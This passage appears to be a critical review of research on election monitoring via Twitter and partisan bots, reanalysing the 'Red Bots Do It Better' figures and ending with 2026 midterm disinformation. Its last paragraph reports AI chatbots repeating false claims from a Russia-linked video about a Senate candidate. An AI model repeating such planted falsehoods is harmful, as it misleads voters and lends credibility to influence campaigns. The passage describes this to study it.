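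That measures whether the classifier recognises a report, but the report may still be false. Mebane and colleagues say they generally can't know whether an incident took place. Users whose profiles resembled those of Republicans were more likely to tweet about problems with voting or registration, while users who resembled Democrats tweeted more about long queues and voting successfully. The two groups may have had different experiences, or described similar ones differently.

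In *Election Monitoring Using Twitter*, Adams-Cohen, Hao and colleagues describe how a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had tested a similar idea on the 2014 midterms and the 2016 primaries. The Caltech monitor also ran on election day in 2018. It collected tweets about fraud and suppression and sorted them by the state they mentioned, regardless of where the users lived. Adams-Cohen reports that by noon Pacific time the monitor had detected an unusually high number of tweets about Georgia, which the #ivoted comparison had missed. But the state's race for governor had already attracted many accusations of voter suppression, so the monitor may have measured public attention as much as trouble at polling places.

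During the 2022 midterms, reports of real problems quickly mixed with claims of fraud. Ballot scanners in Arizona malfunctioned, and reports of this began as early as 6:20 in the morning. *ElectionRumors2022* (2024), a data set of election rumours on Twitter, includes an early tweet about the scanners with 4,138 retweets. The tweet mainly passed on information about the faults, but people who commented on it treated them as evidence of a deliberate plan. A monitor would have been right to flag Arizona that morning, although the volume of fraud claims was not a measure of actual fraud.

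One signal that doesn't depend on social media is the number of provisional ballots, which election officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *2018 EAVS Report*, officials who know a district's usual rate of provisional ballots could notice problems with voter registration data or electronic poll books while voting is still under way. The count can include some people whom #ivoted misses, because a voter whose name is missing from the register may well be given a provisional ballot.

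More recent work often uses reports that citizens send to election monitors. *Uchaguzi-2022* (2024), a data set from Kenya's 2022 election, has a category that covers eligible voters who were turned away. In *Scaling Crowdsourced Election Monitoring*, Magomere and Hale (2025) trained classifiers on 14,181 Kenyan reports sent by text message, WhatsApp, Twitter and other channels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100%. Their best models scored 77% at separating informative reports from the rest and 75% at sorting the informative ones by type. A model trained only on Kenyan reports fell to 59% on reports from Nigeria's 2023 election, and adding 105 labelled Nigerian examples raised that to 63%. The classifier also found 73% of the informative reports in English but only 52% of those in Swahili, though the Swahili test had just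 87 reports. Magomere and Hale still rely on volunteers to verify reports before publication, but expect the software to reduce the number they have to check.

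## What partisan bots did and how far people responded

In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri and colleagues used the general election tweets to compare how liberal and conservative bots behaved and how much people engaged with them. Some of the accounts they labelled as bots were probably people.

### The four groups

Combining the bot labels with the political labels gave four groups:

| Group | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account |
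|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal humans | 386,391 | 957,726 | 2.5 |
| Conservative humans | 122,761 | 476,231 | 3.9 |
| Liberal bots | 82,118 | 288,659 | 3.5 |
| Conservative bots | 49,488 | 364,727 | 7.4 |

The paper calls the posts "tweets", but its percentages only work if they include retweets and replies.

Conservative bots were the smallest group but by far the most active per account. The team labelled 29% of the conservative accounts as bots, compared with 18% of the liberal ones. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about three to one among humans and by less than two to one among bots.

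There may have been more automation on the right, or Botometer may simply have given conservative users higher scores. An earlier study of accounts that had spread Russian trolls' posts in 2016, *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018), found a mean bot score of 0.29 for conservatives and 0.18 for liberals. That difference fits both explanations, but if conservative accounts also scored closer to the threshold in 2018, more of them could have been misclassified as bots.

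### Were the liberal bots more inflammatory?

To compare topics, Luceri and colleagues listed the 20 hashtags that each side's bots used most, leaving out general ones such as #midterms. They then checked which were missing from the 50 hashtags most used by humans of the same leaning. Conservative bots matched their human counterparts more closely than liberal bots did. The researchers also concluded that liberal bots were more inflammatory, giving #ImpeachTrump, #ImpeachKavanaugh and #FlipTheSenate as examples.

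The hashtags don't support that second conclusion. The liberal list includes #FlipTheSenate, an ordinary campaign slogan, as well as #RegisterToVote and #GOTV (get out the vote). The conservative list includes #StopTheSteal, #DemocratsAreDangerous, #VoterFraud and two hashtags from the QAnon conspiracy theory. It also has #BrowardCounty and #PalmBeachCounty, named after two Florida counties at the centre of that year's recount dispute. Most readers would probably find accusations of a stolen election at least as provocative as a call for impeachment.

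Ferrara and colleagues didn't measure tone. They seem to have treated hashtags that were unusual among liberal humans as a sign of provocation, but a bot can differ from its human counterparts without being more extreme than the other side's bots. The liberal hashtag list also includes #MAGA and #TrumpTrain. Liberals may have used these to mock or reach Trump's supporters, or some accounts may have had the wrong political label.

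### Whom the bots retweeted

Bots on both sides mostly retweeted accounts of their own leaning. Conservative bots retweeted other conservative bots 43% of the time and conservative humans 52%. Liberal bots retweeted other liberal bots 22% of the time and liberal humans 71%. Luceri and colleagues interpreted the difference as two strategies, with conservative bots engaging with both bots and humans while liberal bots focused on humans.

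A calculation from the paper's figures suggests a simpler explanation. Both kinds of bot could have followed the same rule of retweeting posts from their own side at random. Bots wrote about 43% of conservative posts (364,727 of 840,958) and 23% of liberal posts (288,659 of 1,246,385), so under this rule conservative bots would have retweeted other bots about 43% of the time and liberal bots about 23%. The actual shares, counting only retweets within each side, were 45% and 24%.

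Humans were more selective. Conservative humans retweeted conservative bots 28% of the time, and liberal humans retweeted liberal bots 16% of the time. Both rates are about two thirds of what random choice would give, so both groups showed a similar preference for posts by humans.

### Were conservative bots more central?

Luceri and colleagues measured how well connected each account was in the retweet network. Out-degree centrality is the number of accounts that an account retweeted, and in-degree centrality is the number of accounts that retweeted it, each divided by the largest number possible. Conservative bots had the highest averages on both measures.

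The out-degree result adds almost nothing to the figures for posts per account. Average out-degree, in millionths, was 7.81 for conservative bots, 4.14 for conservative humans, 3.70 for liberal bots and 2.66 for liberal humans. Dividing each average by the group's posts per account gives between 1.05 and 1.07 for all four groups. Conservative bots retweeted more accounts because they posted more. The in-degree result is better evidence of reach because it depends on what other accounts did.

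Luceri and colleagues also examined the network's k-cores, for values of k up to 30. The 10-core, for example, is what remains after repeatedly removing accounts with fewer than ten links, until every account left has at least ten links to the others. As k rose, conservative bots made up a growing share of the remaining accounts and liberal humans a shrinking share, while the shares of liberal bots and conservative humans hardly changed.

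Ferrara describes this as a "premium position" from which conservative bots may have affected the spread of information. That is possible, but an account can also enter a high k-core by retweeting many well-connected accounts, even if few people retweet it. Very active accounts are therefore more likely to enter one, whether or not software runs them.

The later study of the whole year before the midterms supports this explanation. Luceri and colleagues separated "hyperactive" accounts, which were active over more than one day and averaged more than one tweet a day, from ordinary ones. Hyperactive accounts were 9% of the total and posted 72% of the tweets. Hyperactive bots became more dominant as k rose, but among ordinary accounts humans were more central. Much of the bots' centrality therefore seems to come from a hyperactive minority.

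There is also contrary evidence from outside the United States. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied tweets about the French Yellow Vest protests of 2018 and the Catalan independence referendum of 2017. They classed Twitter-verified accounts that behaved like bots, such as those of news organisations and journalists, as a separate "media" category. These made up less than 1% of accounts but were retweeted the most. After controlling for followers, accounts followed and retweets made, the researchers found unverified bots were only slightly more central than humans.

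Luceri and colleagues used no such category or controls in the midterm comparison, so a newspaper's automated account could count as a partisan bot and raise the average for its side. Adding both would have made the midterm result much easier to interpret, even though the French and Catalan events differ from an American election and people there still saw plenty of content from bots.

### Four measures of engagement

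To measure how people responded, Luceri and colleagues defined four ratios and calculated them separately for each side:

- **Retweet pervasiveness:** human retweets of bots ÷ all human retweets
- **Reply rate:** human replies to bots ÷ all human replies
- **Human-to-bot rate:** human retweets of bots and replies to bots ÷ all human tweets, retweets and replies
- **Tweet success rate:** bot tweets that at least one human retweeted ÷ all bot tweets

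Conservative bots scored much higher on the first three, which is the basis for the paper's title. But when bots write more of the posts people see, people will retweet them more even if each bot post is no more appealing. The paper doesn't adjust for this, so the last two columns below show each result divided by the bots' share of that side's posts (23% for liberals, 43% for conservatives). A value of 1 would mean that people responded to bots in proportion to the bots' share of posts.

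| Measure | Liberal bots | Conservative bots | Liberal, adjusted | Conservative, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweet pervasiveness | 14.1% | 25.6% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Reply rate | 4.5% | 15.5% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Human-to-bot rate | 12.3% | 23.2% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Tweet success rate | 35.3% | 35.0% | – | – |

The gaps in retweets and in the human-to-bot rate practically disappear. The human-to-bot rate largely repeats the retweet measure, so it is hardly separate evidence. The first three results can all be true only if retweets made up more than three quarters of what humans posted on each side. The gap in replies shrinks from more than threefold to a little under twofold.

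This adjustment is rough because the post counts include retweets and replies. When someone retweets a retweet, Twitter credits the author of the original tweet, so the bots' share of original tweets would be a better divisor, but the paper doesn't give that share for each side. In the year-long data, bots wrote 37% of the original tweets but 43% of all posts. If the same was true on both sides in the midterm month, both adjusted retweet values would rise but stay close to each other. If conservative bots wrote relatively few original tweets and liberal bots wrote many, a real gap would reappear.

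The tweet success rate is the share of a bot's tweets that humans retweeted at least once. It already allows for volume, and it was almost the same for both sides. Ferrara and colleagues point out that this rate falls as bots tweet more, and that conservative bots tweeted more. That favours the conservative bots only if their extra tweets were less likely to be retweeted. A better argument for them is that they achieved a similar rate with far fewer people to appeal to, since the data included 122,761 conservative humans and 386,391 liberal ones. However, the rate counts a tweet with one retweet the same as a tweet with a thousand.

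Conservative bots supplied much more of their side's content than liberal bots did of theirs, and people on their side retweeted them more often in total. The figures don't show that they were better at getting people to retweet a given post. "Red Bots Do It Better" therefore claims more than the figures support, except perhaps for replies.

### Strategy or failure to notice

Luceri and colleagues ended by asking whether conservative bots were more effective because of their strategy or because people failed to recognise them as bots.

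Experiments offer some support for the second possibility. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, asked 656 people to tell bots from humans on Twitter. Republicans did worse than Democrats and more often mistook conservative bots for humans, while Democrats more often mistook conservative humans for bots. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports a later experiment in which 619 participants' judgements of human and bot profiles also varied systematically with their party leaning. The 452 Twitter users surveyed for the same paper tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents.

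These experiments make it plausible that conservatives replied to bots without realising it. However, participants who are looking for bots may be more careful than people scrolling through election news. Not noticing bots should also have led to more retweets per post, but the adjusted figures show no such difference.

Mislabelling could also explain the replies. If more of the supposed conservative bots were really very active people, other conservatives would have replied to them as they reply to anyone. The year-long study partly fits this idea. More than a third of human retweets went to bots, close to the bots' 37% share of original tweets, but only about 12% of human replies did. Luceri and colleagues suggest that bots weren't sophisticated enough to hold people's attention in a conversation. If so, a group of "bots" that receives many replies may contain more humans. Only a manual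 check of the accounts that received the replies could settle this.

### The same accounts in 2016 and 2018

Luceri, Deb, Giordano and Ferrara followed up with *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections* (2019), which studies accounts that tweeted about both the 2016 and 2018 elections. Ferrara reports that about 278,000 accounts appeared in both collections and 245,000 remained after cleaning. Botometer labelled 12.6% of them as bots.

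The main comparison is of the time between tweets for bots and humans. In 2016 the two patterns differed clearly, especially for gaps between ten minutes and three hours, and bots posted faster. By 2018 the patterns were statistically indistinguishable. The opinions of candidates expressed in bots' tweets had also moved closer to those of human users. The follow-up study also describes bots that spread online polls, which people can take part in rather than just read.

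The authors concluded that bots had evolved to escape detection. Many of the accounts may have belonged to people, though, which would explain why they posted like people. Mislabelling alone doesn't easily explain why the same accounts had looked different in 2016, which supports the idea that bots had become better disguised. But Botometer tends to give heavy tweeters higher scores, so the 2016 difference could partly reflect how much these accounts tweeted.

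The 2018 data are also sparse. The 245,000 accounts contributed 8.3 million tweets in 2016 but only 660,000 in 2018, or fewer than three each. That leaves about 8 million gaps between tweets to analyse for 2016 and at most 415,000 for 2018. Many of these would not be true gaps, because the account may have posted tweets in between without any of the five keywords. The analysis could easily have missed a real difference in timing, so the evidence for better disguise is weaker than the similarity of the two curves suggests.

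Timing also can't establish that bots influenced people. Ferrara found that bots' posts about MacronLeaks, a campaign to smear Emmanuel Macron before the 2017 French presidential election, often rose slightly before humans' posts did. He took this as a sign that bots can set off a wave of human posts.

A Granger causality test checks whether adding past bot activity to past human activity improves predictions of later human activity. Despite the name, a positive result doesn't establish a cause. If automated accounts react to a news story within seconds and people within minutes, bots will appear to lead even if nobody has read their posts. The test also relies on existing labels of accounts as bot or human, so it can't distinguish a well-disguised bot from a mislabelled person.

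### Later elections

Ferrara's group returned to partisan bots in *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 240 million tweets from June to September 2020. The group labelled the 10% of accounts with the highest Botometer scores as bots and the 10% with the lowest as humans, and excluded the rest. This avoids most of the ambiguous cases near a threshold, but it fixes the proportion of bots in advance, so it can't show how common they were.

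They used campaign hashtags to identify political leaning and counted almost 85,000 right-leaning bots and just over 18,000 left-leaning ones. Liberal bots had been the larger group in 2018, but the two studies assigned political leanings so differently that the reversal may not be real. Right-leaning bots posted steadily, while left-leaning bots were active mainly around particular events. On both sides, more than 80% of retweets stayed within the same camp, and bots mostly retweeted humans. About 13% of accounts that endorsed a conspiracy theory were likely bots, compared with 5% of those that never shared one. Chang and colleagues nevertheless thought that people organising themselves around extreme ideas had become a bigger problem than bots, and that manipulation had shifted from foreign to domestic sources.

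Foreign operations were prominent again before the midterms of 3 November 2026. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. The posts included AI-generated clips on X that showed actors such as Robert De Niro attacking Democrats. Inflated counts make such videos look popular and make views a poor measure of how many people saw them. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, cites people familiar with US intelligence who considered Russia the most aggressive country online, with China and Iran also active. False stories also reached people through chatbots and search. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*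 reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.
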